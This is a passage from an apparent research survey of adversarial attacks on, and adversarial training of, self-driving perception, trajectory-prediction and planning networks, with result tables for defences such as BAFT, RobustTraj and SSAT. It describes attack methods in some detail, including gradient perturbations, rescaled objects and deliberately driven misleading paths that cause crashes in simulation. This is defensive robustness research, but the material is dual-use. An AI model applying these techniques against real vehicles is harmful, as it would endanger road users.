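| 3DSSD | 71.5 | 69.9 | 13.6 | 34.7 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 | 70.9 | 10.5 | 38.4 |

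Seven detectors lost between 1.2 and 4.3 points on clean scans, and PV-RCNN gained 2.3. The attacked scores of SECOND, PDV and Part-A² should be read with caution, because after training these detectors did better under attack than on clean scans, which a genuine attack would not cause. Zhang and colleagues mention overfitting to the adversarial examples. The reversed direction of the attack may also contribute. Because all three detectors use voxels, the attack moves points in the direction that should make detection easier according to the gradient, and a detector trained on such scans may learn to exploit the shifts. The results for 3DSSD and PointRCNN are more believable, since both read points directly and PGD works well on them. After training, they kept about half of their clean mAP under attack.

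Training against removed points gave smaller gains. Under attack, mAP rose by 0.8 to 21.6 points for seven detectors and fell by 1.2 for 3DSSD. Training against added points made the two detectors that read points directly much less accurate. PointRCNN's mAP fell from 72.6 to 36.9 on clean data and from 56.8 to 30.4 under attack.

To reduce such losses, Zhang and colleagues proposed balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which trains on each scan in both its clean and its attacked form and gives more weight to whichever the detector currently handles worse. The total loss is

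w_clean · L_clean + w_adv · L_adv

where the two weights add up to 1 and depend on the losses themselves. If the clean loss is 1 and the adversarial loss is 2, for example, their formula gives the adversarial scan about 70% of the weight. Against moved points, BAFT gave all eight detectors higher clean mAP than plain adversarial training, and five of them also beat or came within half a point of ordinary training. Six of the eight had lower mAP under attack than after plain adversarial training. Against added points, BAFT brought PointRCNN's clean mAP back to 63.1, still well below the original 72.6.

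A detector's input features can matter as much as its training. PointPillars sorts points into vertical columns and describes each point partly by its distance from the column's centre and from the average of the column's points. When Zhang and colleagues removed these two distances, the detector kept 64% of its clean mAP under the attack on point positions, while the standard version kept 7%.

### Objects of unusual size

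Most cars in a dataset are about the same size, and detectors come to rely on this. Lu and Radha's attack exploits this by enlarging or shrinking each object's points and its ground-truth bounding box together, so unlike the other attacks on LiDAR, it changes the correct output.

Their strongest attack tries a range of sizes for each object and picks the smallest change that brings the IoU of the detector's box below 0.7. It needs only the detector's outputs. A simpler "blind" attack scales every object by the same factor and needs no access to the detector.

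The defence uses five rescaled copies of the KITTI training set, 18,560 scenes in total, with object sizes spread evenly over a range around the average. The paper calls these copies adversarial examples, but their sizes were chosen without checking where the current detector failed, so the method is closer to data augmentation than to min-max training. The next table shows AP on KITTI for detectors trained on sizes up to 40% above or below the average. The attack in the table is the blind one with a 20% change.

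| Detector | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 73.8 | 72.9 | 26.8 | 72.4 |
| SECOND | 75.0 | 75.5 | 19.4 | 75.6 |
| Part-A² | 76.9 | 76.1 | 25.7 | 75.6 |

The defence removes nearly all the damage with almost no downside, but it works only for sizes inside the training range. When Lu and Radha trained SECOND on sizes within 20% of the average and tested it against the strongest attack, with size changes of up to 40%, the detector found 21% of objects. With the wider training range, it found 64%.

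### Camera detectors

A detector with a single camera has to estimate distance from one flat image, so its scores are low even without an attack. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AdvMono3D*, built an attack around this weakness. A monocular detector has separate losses for an object's outline in the image, its 3D size and heading, and its depth, which is its distance from the camera. Their attack is a version of PGD that increases one loss per step and cycles through the three. The depth loss is

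(√2 / σ) · |D − d| + log σ

where D is the predicted depth, d the true depth and σ the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. A large σ softens the penalty for a wrong depth, but the log σ term stops the network from claiming high uncertainty everywhere.

Li and colleagues trained with three attack steps, one for each loss, and a perturbation budget of 3 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Their method, DART3D, adds a denoiser, a small network that processes the image before detection. Given the perturbed image x + δ, the denoiser learns to output x − δ, the original image minus the perturbation. Since δ makes detection harder, x − δ should make it easier than x does. DART3D turns the denoiser on at random half of the time, both in training and in use, so that an attacker can't tell whether the denoiser will process the image.

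The table shows AP for cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI. The four existing detectors received plain adversarial training with the same attack.

| Detector | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUPNet | 16.4 | 13.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| MonoDLE | 12.3 | 10.1 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| MonoDDE | 16.3 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| DID-M3D | 17.1 | 13.2 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
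| DART3D | – | 14.9 | – | 8.0 |

Adversarial training lowered the existing detectors' clean AP by 17 to 23%, compared with at most 6% for the LiDAR detectors that Zhang and colleagues trained against moved points. Depth is probably part of the reason, since a small error in distance is enough for a predicted box to count as wrong. DART3D did better on both measures, but some of its advantage may come from hiding the denoiser's state. An attacker who expects the random switch can average the gradient over both versions.

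A bird's-eye-view detector merges images from several cameras on a car into one overhead map of the surroundings. *SABER* (2025) tested adversarial training on one such detector, BEVDet. The training replaced 10% of the data with PGD images, made in 20 steps with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and ran for two epochs (passes through the data). The retrained detector was then tested with a 3D object inserted into the scene. The object still caused a large drop in accuracy, even though it had been optimised against the original BEVDet. The adversarial training was light, so the result mainly shows that resistance to pixel noise doesn't automatically carry over to physical objects.

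*Adv3D* (2023) trains camera detectors on physical attacks. It renders a vehicle with an adversarial surface texture and pastes it into 30% of the training images. These textures also work on detectors they weren't made for, so the method reuses them instead of computing a new attack at each training step.

### Several sensors and several cars

*Sensor Adversarial Traits* (2021) found that combining a camera with LiDAR gave one detector, AVOD, little protection, even though an attacker would seem to have to mislead both sensors. The paper's attack succeeded on 94% of 10,920 vehicles in KITTI and on 97% of pedestrians and cyclists.

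Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, adversarially trained a detector that combines camera images and LiDAR scans. The attack used in training optimises the shape and texture of a single object and renders it into both inputs. This training, together with a denoising step inside the network, made the detector much harder to fool. False detections remained a problem, partly because the detector matched some laser points with the wrong pixels.

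Cars that share sensor data can also be attacked by another vehicle that sends false data. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defense that doesn't use adversarial training. The car compares what it detects alone with what it detects using data from a random group of other cars, and trusts the group only if the two results roughly agree. Otherwise it tries another group. Larger groups give a better view but are more likely to include an attacker. If one car in five is malicious, a random group of three is free of attackers about half the time, and a group of six about a quarter of the time. Because the method doesn't rely on examples of past attacks, it can also work against new ones.

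### Newer detectors and training methods

Newer detectors are more accurate than those tested from 2020 to 2023. On nuScenes, PointPillars reaches 35.9 mAP, while the more recent FocalFormer3D reaches 70.5. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the newer designs are also more robust. It compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with two recent ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, under five attacks designed for LiDAR. The table gives the share of AP for cars that each detector lost on nuScenes under three of these attacks.

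| Detector | Clean mAP | Points added | Points moved | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 35.9 | 85.4% | 10.0% | 25.9% |
| CenterPoint | 58.0 | 3.9% | 65.5% | 15.1% |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9 | 32.2% | 20.2% | 24.6% |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 7.8% | 38.9% | 20.6% |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the recent detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors. FocalFormer3D lost 88.5% of its AP for cars on Waymo when the attack moved points, even though Waymo's scans are denser. The attacks also left many of the remaining boxes facing the wrong way, which can mislead the modules that predict where other vehicles will go. A black-box attack caused losses of only 2.6% at most on nuScenes.

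The ranking of detectors by vulnerability depends heavily on the attack. In the earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues, PointPillars was the most vulnerable to moved points and among the least vulnerable to added ones. The 2026 results show the reverse. The two sets of tests used different datasets, attack methods and attack budgets, so neither ranking shows which detector is safer in general. Chandorkar and colleagues recommend adding adversarial examples to the training data but report no results for a detector trained that way.

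*INTACT* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more elaborate training method for LiDAR. First, a "teacher" network learns from many small tasks with different kinds of noise. Its gradients then show which points matter most for recognising an object. A "student" network trains on scans in which these points are missing or noisy, while a third network searches for the changes that most worsen the student's performance. The student's loss combines its error on clean scans, its error on altered scans and the difference between its gradients and the teacher's. During training, the noise grows stronger and the share of altered points falls from 90% to 50%.

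On KITTI, removing half the points cut PointPillars' average precision (AP) for cars from 77.3 to 56.1. Adversarial training with gradually harder examples raised it to 68.4, and the full INTACT method raised it to 75.8. With random noise on the point positions, the corresponding scores were 50.9, 67.2 and 73.0. Pedestrian detection recovered less. Noise cut the pedestrian score of CenterFormer, a newer detector, from 78.0 to 39.2, and INTACT raised it only to 52.9. Darabi and colleagues did not test against an attack optimised to fool the trained detector, so their results are good evidence of tolerance to poor sensor data but not of resistance to an attacker. They also give no scores on clean data after training.

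### Overfitting to the training attack

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, argue that adversarially trained detectors overfit to the attacks in their training data and stay vulnerable to others. They studied attacks that use printed patches against camera detectors that draw 2D boxes in the image, not 3D ones. They trained one detector against patches on people and another against patches on stop signs, and report that neither generalised well to unfamiliar attacks. Both also lost accuracy on clean images, with mAP falling from 56.2 to 53.9 on COCO, a general photo dataset.

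Two detectors, each trained on patches for a single class, are a narrow test of adversarial training as a whole. The results for 3D detectors support the argument only in part. Training BEVDet on pixel noise did not protect it from a physical object, and SECOND failed on sizes outside its training range. But training PIXOR on free shapes also protected it against altered couches and tables, and the detectors that Zhang and colleagues trained with BAFT did better than ordinary ones on scans with simulated snow, missing laser beams and interference from other sensors. Protection seems to extend furthest when the training attacks cover a wide range of conditions.

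AdROD itself uses no adversarial examples. A small network turns random numbers into slight changes to a standard detector's weights, producing ten different detectors for each camera frame. Each detector also learns to read images whose pixels are shuffled within 4 × 4 blocks, in an order set by the same random numbers. A patch that fools one detector is therefore less likely to fool the others, and the attacker can't know in advance which ten will be running. The simplest way to combine the detectors, keeping every object that any of them finds, cut the success rate of an attack on stop signs from 72.8% to 19.5%, but false alarms helped to lower clean mAP to 42.4. Wu and colleagues recovered most of the loss by keeping uncertain objects only where the detectors disagree strongly, which is a sign of an attack. This raised clean mAP to 54.1, close to that of the adversarially trained detectors.

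Unlike adversarial training, AdROD slows detection. Running ten detectors per frame cut the rate on a small vehicle computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. A second version of AdROD runs the extra detectors only when an object that the car has been tracking suddenly disappears. It ran at 68.7 frames per second in normal driving and 13.9 under attack, but it can't help with an object that the standard detector has never detected.

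## 2022–2026: Adversarial training of trajectory predictors

A trajectory predictor takes the recent movements of nearby road users and forecasts where they will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses these forecasts to decide, for instance, whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in. In adversarial training of predictors, the adversary alters the recorded path that the network receives as input. Such a path, unlike a pattern of pixels, can occur on the road if another driver drives it. The predictor learns to forecast correctly despite the alteration, whereas training against generated traffic teaches a driving policy to avoid crashes. Plain adversarial training gave predictors moderate protection but made their forecasts from unaltered paths much worse. It worked well only after researchers designed an attack for this kind of network and added loss terms to stabilise the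 training.

### A car that drives a misleading path

On nuScenes, a predictor usually receives the last four positions of each road user, half a second apart, and forecasts the next 12, which cover six seconds. The average error is the mean distance between the forecast and the real path, and the final error is the distance at the last point. Many predictors output several possible futures, since a car near a junction may turn or go straight. Researchers then often score only the one closest to the real path.

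A small change to a car's past positions can cause a large error in its forecast. Suppose a predictor assumes that a car will keep the speed it had between its last two positions, recorded half a second apart. Moving the last position one metre forward makes the car seem 2 metres per second faster and puts the six-second forecast 13 metres too far along the road.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues attacked three predictors in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), using 100 scenes from each of three datasets. In their threat model, the attacker drives one car near the self-driving car, along a path computed to maximise the forecast's error. No position may move by more than one metre, which keeps a car of normal width inside its lane. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's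 average. The attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD) and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it breaks a limit.

The average error rose by 167% and the final error by 150%. In 62% of attacks, the forecast moved by more than half a lane's width on average, enough to put the car in the wrong lane. Even with a limit of 20 centimetres, the average error on one dataset, Apolloscape, rose by 86%. Black-box attacks did about as much damage as white-box ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small search space. Six past positions are 12 numbers, compared with 49,152 for the camera image in the steering example.

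In one scene, a car driving straight seemed to be changing lanes. The planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, would have braked at 12 m/s², hard enough to risk a rear-end collision.

The altered paths often speed up and slow down, which normal paths rarely do, so Zhang and colleagues tried two defences based on this pattern. One added random perturbations to the training paths, and the other smoothed all paths during both training and use. Together, they cut the error under attack by 26%, even though the attacker knew about the defences, but raised the error without an attack by 11%. Zhang and colleagues rejected adversarial training because it takes a lot of computation and because they expected it to generalise poorly to attackers with other goals.

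### Keeping the altered path drivable

An attack that no real car could carry out reveals little about safety, and training on it may teach the network the wrong thing. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) found that 9 to 14% of the paths from the earlier attack required impossibly sharp turns. That attack based its limits on statistics of the recorded data, which are unreliable. For example, the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage.

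Their attack changes how the car is driven instead of moving its positions directly. It uses a bicycle model, a standard simplification of how a car moves. At each step, the car has a position (x, y), a heading φ and a speed v, and the driver chooses an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is how tightly the path bends. After a short time Δt, the new values are

v′ = v + a · Δt

φ′ = φ + v · κ · Δt

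x′ = x + v · cos φ · Δt

y′ = y + v · sin φ · Δt

Positions half a second apart are too sparse to recover the real acceleration and curvature. AdvDO therefore first searches for controls that take a simulated car smoothly through the recorded points. It then adjusts those controls with PGD to increase the forecast error, while penalty terms keep the path close to the original and away from other cars. The simulated car follows a differentiable bicycle model, so the attack can compute how slightly more braking or steering would change the forecast.

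The main target was AgentFormer, a transformer-based predictor whose error averaged 1.83 metres on clean data. With realistic limits on the car's motion, the earlier attack raised the error only to 1.88 metres, while AdvDO raised it to 3.39 metres. Five licensed drivers reviewed 50 of the altered paths and, on average, judged that only about two broke traffic rules.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues also connected the predictor to two planners and tested them under attack on 150 scenes. One planner was rule-based, and the other used model predictive control (MPC), which searches for the best sequence of controls. When each made a single six-second plan, the rule-based planner crashed in 26 scenes and the MPC planner in 10. When they replanned every half second, the numbers fell to 12 and 7. The MPC planner also left the road in 43 scenes with a single plan and 23 with replanning.

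A first attempt at adversarial training used AdvDO's paths to train AgentFormer. The model's error under attack fell from 3.39 to 2.54 metres. Its miss rate, the share of forecasts that end up too far from the real path, fell from 44.0% to 36.4% under attack but rose from 28.2% to 35.1% on clean data. Training on the earlier, less realistic attack gave worse results on both clean and attacked data.

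### How random sampling hides the gradient

In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) investigated why plain adversarial training does poorly on predictors and designed RobustTraj to address the causes.

One reason is how predictors produce several futures. AgentFormer turns the past paths X into an encoding, f(X), and uses it to compute the mean and spread of a normal distribution. It draws several random codes from this distribution, and a decoder uses each code, together with the encoding, to produce one possible future. One code might lead to a left turn and another to driving straight.

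A PGD attack uses gradients to search for a small change to the past trajectory that makes the forecast worse. With random codes, the gradient may point in different directions for different draws, so the attack's steps partly cancel out and it finds only weak perturbations. Training on these gives weak protection, as it did with FGSM, but here the cause is the network's randomness.

The solution is to remove the randomness during the attack. The deterministic attack replaces the random codes with the mean of the distribution, μ(X + δ), and looks for the perturbation that maximises

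‖g(μ(X + δ), X + δ) − Y‖²

where g is the part of the network that produces the forecast and Y is the real future path. The same perturbation now always gives the same forecast, so the gradient is consistent from one step to the next. The network still draws random codes when it learns from the perturbed paths and when it makes forecasts.

### Stabilising the training

The limit on δ restricts how far the path can move but not how much its encoding changes, so under stronger attacks the network may magnify a half-metre shift in the path into a large change in the encoding. If the encodings become too noisy, the network can reduce its training loss by ignoring them and producing futures from the random codes alone.

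Cao, Xu and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that adversarial training can make a network ignore its input. They trained a network to complete a digit from its top-left quarter. After training on clean images, the network's drawings matched the quarter. After training on adversarial images, it drew the same digit for a given random code, whichever quarter it received. A predictor that fails in this way would forecast typical traffic regardless of what the car in front was doing.

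RobustTraj therefore minimises a loss with three terms:

L(X + δ, Y) + L(X, Y) + β · ‖f(X + δ) − f(X)‖

The first term is the usual adversarial training loss. The second term applies the same loss to the clean path, which gives the network fixed examples to learn from while the perturbations keep changing. The last term, with a weight β of 0.1, keeps the encodings of the clean and perturbed paths close together.

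The method also adds new training paths to limit how much adversarial training worsens ordinary forecasts. A bicycle model generates these paths by pushing each car forwards, backwards, left or right, while keeping it in its lane and away from other cars. Training uses two PGD steps per batch, because one step gave worse results and more than two made little difference.

### What each part contributes

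Against attacks that could shift positions by at most half a metre, RobustTraj cut AgentFormer's average error by 46%, from 5.09 to 2.73 metres, while raising its error on clean data by 3%, from 1.86 to 1.91 metres. Plain adversarial training cut the error under attack only to 3.81 metres and raised the error on clean data by 35%, to 2.52 metres.

Cao, Xu and colleagues tested the parts one by one on a smaller version of AgentFormer. The table gives the average error in metres, with perturbations limited to one metre in both training and testing.

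| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| With the deterministic attack | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| … and the encoding term | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| … and the clean-data term | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| … and the added paths (RobustTraj) | 2.11 | 3.82 |

Nearly all the robustness comes from the deterministic attack, which more than halves the error left by plain adversarial training. The other parts mainly restore accuracy on clean data. Without them, the network would still be 24% worse than an ordinary one in normal traffic. So even a single module with about a dozen input numbers per car needed its own attack and several extra loss terms. By contrast, the LiDAR detectors that Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained against shifts in point positions lost only a few points of accuracy with a plain one-step attack.

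The attack in these tests can move positions in ways that no car could drive, so it exaggerates the danger. RobustTraj also protects against a more realistic attack. Under the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues, which limits speed and acceleration, the full AgentFormer's error was 3.34 metres after ordinary training, 3.52 after plain adversarial training and 2.21 with RobustTraj.

### The test with a planner

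To test whether lower forecast error makes driving safer, Cao, Xu and colleagues connected AgentFormer to an MPC planner and attacked it over a series of frames, with perturbations limited to one metre. The car crashed into other vehicles in 10 cases with the ordinary predictor. It avoided all 10 crashes with RobustTraj, which they describe as a 100% reduction in serious accidents.

The test was small. Even if the 10 cases were a random sample of dangerous scenes, zero crashes would be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 26%. The paper doesn't report the total number of scenes or whether the robust predictor caused crashes in scenes where the ordinary one had not. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. Still, the test measured what happened to the whole car, although only the predictor received adversarial training and the planner was unchanged.

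### Training on driving intentions

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, addressed the worry that adversarial training protects only against the attack used in training. They considered three attacks, each limited to one metre. The first increases the average error in any direction, the second pushes the forecast sideways, and the third pushes it forwards.

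The SSAT method makes the predictor represent each car's behaviour in terms a driver would recognise. Part of the network's internal code represents direction (straight on, left or right). Another number represents time headway, the gap in seconds to the car in front. The rest captures everything else. Additional networks push each part towards a realistic distribution, such as the log-normal distribution of headways in city traffic.

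When a recording clearly shows what a car did, the network also learns to predict the car's direction and headway correctly under attack. If an attack changes the predicted direction, this part of the loss gets extra weight. The network learns the car's general direction, such as straight on, before it learns the exact position. The training is "semi-supervised" because only some recordings have direction and headway labels.

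Across three datasets and three attacks, SSAT reduced errors under attack by 26 to 73% compared with the original predictor, based on the LaneGCN network. The table shows errors in metres on the Argoverse 1 dataset. For the sideways and forward attacks, the table includes only the error in the direction of the attack.

| Training | Clean | Any direction | Sideways | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
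| Ordinary | 1.43 | 5.17 | 1.66 | 3.78 |
| Plain adversarial training | 1.67 | 3.79 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| SSAT | 1.75 | 3.51 | 0.61 | 1.76 |
| SSAT with mixed data | 1.64 | 3.73 | 0.72 | 2.13 |

SSAT improved robustness more than plain adversarial training did, but it also reduced accuracy more. Its clean error was 22% higher than that of ordinary training on Argoverse 1 and 52% higher on Argoverse 2. Mixing clean and attacked scenes in training recovered some of the lost accuracy but reduced robustness. RobustTraj reduced clean accuracy by only 3%, but the two methods used different predictors and datasets, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

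SSAT also did better than plain adversarial training against attacks absent from training. When trained only on the any-direction attack, SSAT had an error of 1.45 metres under a forward attack, compared with 2.66 for plain adversarial training. A version of SSAT without labels reached 1.49, so most of this gain came from how the network organises its internal representation.

The choice of training attack also mattered. Under the any-direction attack, the error was 3.33 metres after plain adversarial training on forward attacks, 3.76 metres after training on the any-direction attack itself, and 4.28 metres after training on sideways attacks. Zhang and colleagues' concern about poor generalisation is therefore justified for some training attacks but not for others.

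### The recorded future as the correct answer

Adversarial training needs a correct answer for every altered input. RobustTraj and SSAT both use the car's recorded future, assuming that it stays valid after a small change to the past. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumption can fail. Suppose an attacker wants to turn left while appearing to go straight on. The altered approach may leave the car too fast or too far over to make the turn. The car then goes straight on, so a forecast that it would do so is correct, even though training against the recorded left turn would count it as an error.

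One attack alters another car's past and future trajectory together and limits both changes, so that the car can still complete its original manoeuvre. In a second attack from the same work, the car hits the self-driving car while the forecast shows it passing safely.

The objection applies to training as well as testing. If the recorded future cannot be reached from the perturbed history, adversarial training teaches the predictor to forecast something that cannot happen. Jiao and colleagues assume that the recorded future remains correct because the perturbation is small, but the constant-speed example shows that a change of one metre can imply a very different future. Such wrong training targets may cause part of the accuracy loss from adversarial training, although none of these studies measured how much.

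### Newer predictors under attack

Predictors tested in 2025 and 2026 are still easy to mislead. In *STEP* (2025), a benchmark for predictors, attacks of up to one metre raised the error more than sixfold for AutoBot and sevenfold for Wayformer, but by only about 34% for ADAPT. Three of the four predictors were more robust to attack after training on a larger and more varied dataset. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD raised average errors at road crossings from about 0.06 metres to 3.2–3.9 metres.

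Attackers may need less information than most studies assume. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls for more work on black-box attacks, and *DTP-Attack* (2026) has since proposed one against trajectory predictors.

Work on defences has moved towards randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting forecasts. This weakens perturbations tuned to one exact path. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) calls research on countermeasures "very limited". It tests smoothing by averaging 20 forecasts each time, with noise added either to the car's positions or to its controls. The table shows the average error in metres for the predictor Trajectron++ on rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts, at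 the lowest noise level.

| Defence | Clean | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Noise on positions, in use only | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| Noise on controls, in training and in use | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |

Smoothing needs no retraining, but retraining with noise helped a lot here. The error on clean data roughly tripled in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that smoothing doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. The claim holds better for ADAPT, whose clean error on the same data fell from 0.537 to 0.494 metres with noise on its controls. On a second dataset, smoothing barely helped Trajectron++ against attacks of one metre. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues did not compare smoothing with adversarial training, so it is unclear which protects better.

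### Certified forecasts

A certified predictor comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can move its forecast outside a known range, whereas adversarial training shows only that a predictor resists the attacks someone has tried. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) provides such a proof for pedestrian forecasts, using a form of smoothing that takes the median of the noisy forecasts instead of the mean.

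If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has a total length of at most R, each coordinate of the median forecast must stay between two percentiles of the noisy forecasts:

Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With R = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.2, for example, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. More noise narrows the range but makes the forecast less accurate. A filter that removes some of the noise before prediction reduces this cost.

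For the predictor EqMotion, smoothing raised the final error only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres, and the certified worst case was 2.07 metres. However, the guarantee covers only very small changes. R limits the perturbation of the whole path, so if all nine past positions move equally, each can move by only about 3 centimetres. The range is also wide for a planner, since it contained another pedestrian in 57% of cases, while the forecasts themselves led to a collision in 10.6%.

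Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify something different: that the forecast stays within a chosen distance s of the real path. If a share p of the noisy forecasts meets this condition, the guarantee holds for perturbations up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.3 metres and p = 99%, the radius R is about 0.70 metres. The method can certify either the best of several forecasts or all of them. Certifying all of them is harder for predictors designed to produce varied forecasts. In one pedestrian scene, Trajectron++ had a radius of 0.73 metres with s set to 2 metres. AgentFormer had no certified radius with s at 2 metres, and a radius of 0.25 metres with s at 3 metres.

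These radii are much larger than those of Bahari and colleagues, but the guarantee is weaker. An average error of 2 metres is about seven times the normal error of these predictors and could place a pedestrian on the road instead of the pavement. Computing the certificate also requires the pedestrian's actual path, so engineers can use it to test a predictor on recordings, but a car can't use it while driving. Both methods were tested on pedestrians, who move more slowly than the cars in the attacks on RobustTraj and SSAT.

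## 2023–2026: Planning-oriented driving models and the attacks on them

By 2023, planning-oriented models such as UniAD and VAD had replaced steering networks as the leading end-to-end models. The attacks in this section alter camera images or data inside the model, while other traffic behaves normally. They caused large planning errors and many collisions in simulation, but the most damaging ones require access to the car's computer.

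### What passes between the modules

Guan and colleagues call UniAD a turning point because it organises every other task around the final plan. The model first merges the car's camera images into a bird's-eye-view grid, where each cell holds numbers describing one patch of the surroundings. According to *VLP* (2024), five transformer-based modules follow. The tracking module detects road users and follows them between frames, and the mapping module finds lanes, crossings and drivable areas. The motion module forecasts where each road user will go, and the occupancy module predicts which parts of the grid will be occupied. The planning module then outputs the car's path.

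UniAD's modules pass queries to one another, whereas the modules in a traditional pipeline pass finished results, such as a box around each car. A query is a list of numbers that represents one object or road feature, such as a vehicle or a lane, and each module updates it with information from the rest of the scene. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes these queries as the interfaces between modules and notes that they give a richer picture of how road users interact. The tracking and mapping modules send their queries to the motion module, which adds a query for the self-driving car. The planner uses that added query to choose the car's path.

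VAD has a similar structure but drops the occupancy module. It represents the scene as vectors, for example a lane boundary as a series of connected points. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that VAD places explicit constraints on the plan. Vectors also use less memory than UniAD's occupancy grid, which *PPAD* (2023) criticises for needing a lot of memory to cover the whole scene.

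### One loss for all the tasks

Each module has its own loss, such as the distance between forecast and real paths for the motion module. Leaving out the weights on the individual terms, UniAD's training minimises their sum:

L = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occ + L_plan

Because queries are numbers, the gradient of the planning loss can flow back through every module to the camera images. If the planner makes a mistake because the tracker missed a cyclist, training can correct the tracker as well as the planner. *Divide and Merge* (2025) retrained UniAD in two stages, since the later modules learn little from a tracker that doesn't work yet.

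An attacker can use the same gradient to compute how each pixel affects UniAD's planned path. In a traditional pipeline, hand-written rules between modules often block this gradient, so the attacker has to target one module and hope that the error reaches the planner.

### Planners that choose among candidate paths

Many newer planners score a fixed set of candidate paths and drive the one with the highest score, rather than computing a single path from scratch. VADv2, the successor to VAD, moved toward this by giving the planner several possible paths. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) studied four such "generative" planners. DiffusionDrive starts from a small set of typical paths and refines them in two steps before scoring them. The other three, all versions of GTRS, score between 4,096 and 16,384 paths. GTRS-DP uses one score for how closely a path resembles human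 driving, while GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also predict collisions, departures from the road and other safety problems.

When a planner chooses from a list of scored paths, a small change in the scores can cause a large change in the path. If braking behind a stopped car scores 2.0 and driving on scores 1.9, an attacker who shifts the difference by slightly more than 0.1 can make the planner switch from a safe path to a crash. The output of a steering network or UniAD would more often drift gradually from the right answer. None of the four planners checks the chosen path with a separate safety rule before outputting it.

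### Noise in every module

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, attacked UniAD at five points: the camera images, the tracking queries, the map queries, the forecasts for other road users and the query for the car itself. They left out the occupancy output because UniAD uses it only in a final collision check, which blocks the gradient.

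The attack is a version of PGD that updates the noise N at all five points together:

Nᵢ ← Π( Nᵢ + (ε/√k) · sign(∇L_adv) )

Here k is the number of steps (10) and Π is the projection step. The objective L_adv is the sum of the five task losses minus a penalty on the size of the noise. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also ran two attacks on the images alone, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. One computed new noise for each image and the other used the same noise for all images. The table shows the damage module by module on nuScenes.

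| Module and measure | No attack | Same noise on all images | New noise for each image | Noise in every module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking: road users found | 44.9% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Mapping: overlap with true drivable area | 68.8% | 49.7% | 45.3% | 39.6% |
| Motion: forecast error | 0.73 m | 1.12 m | 1.42 m | 2.99 m |
| Occupancy: overlap nearby | 64.0% | 32.9% | 24.9% | 17.6% |
| Planning: error | 1.09 m | 1.31 m | 2.90 m | 5.37 m |
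| Planning: collision rate | 0.32% | 0.45% | 2.27% | 4.33% |

UniAD's planning error without an attack is higher here than the 0.69 metres in the table by Hu and colleagues, probably because studies average the error over the three seconds differently.

The attack on every module caused nearly twice the planning error of the strongest image attack. But it could add noise in four more places, so the comparison mainly shows how much an attacker gains from access to the model's internal data. When the same noise was added to all images, the tracker missed most of the road users it had previously found, yet the plan was only 22 centimetres worse on average. This may mean that UniAD often plans a reasonable path without using much of what it detects. That would fit the earlier finding that a planner can score well on nuScenes from the car's own motion.

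### How an error reaches the plan

*RobustE2E* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of such an attack in a single scene. The disturbed images look normal to a person, but UniAD misses several surrounding vehicles and forecasts that stationary cars behind it will start to move. Its mapping module marks an area ahead on the left as undrivable. The planner takes these errors as input and turns sharply right, onto a lawn.

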